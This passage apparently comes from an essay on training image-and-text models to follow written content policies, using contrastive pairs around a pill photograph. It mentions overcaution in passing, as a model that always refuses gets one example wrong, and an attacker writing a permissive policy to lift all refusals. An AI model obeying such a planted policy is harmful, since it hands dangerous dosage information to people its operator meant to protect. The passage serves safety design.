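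For the photograph of pills, one training example could include a policy for a poison helpline and reward an answer that gives the dangerous dose. Another could combine the same photograph and question with a policy for a children's app and reward an answer that directs the user to help. These two examples would work like a contrastive pair in which the policy changes instead of the image. A model that always refused or always answered would get one of them wrong.

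An operator could then change the rules by editing the written policy, without retraining the model. But the ability to follow the policy would still be in the weights, so later fine-tuning could damage it as it damages ordinary refusals. Developers would also have to decide who may write the policy. If any user could replace it, an attacker could write one that allows everything, so a developer would probably want to keep some refusals fixed regardless of the policy.

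Images would make the task harder, because a model that misreads a picture will apply even a well-written policy wrongly. Even the best model in Helbling and colleagues' tests often misjudged whether a picture complied with a written policy, although the pictures were deliberately difficult.
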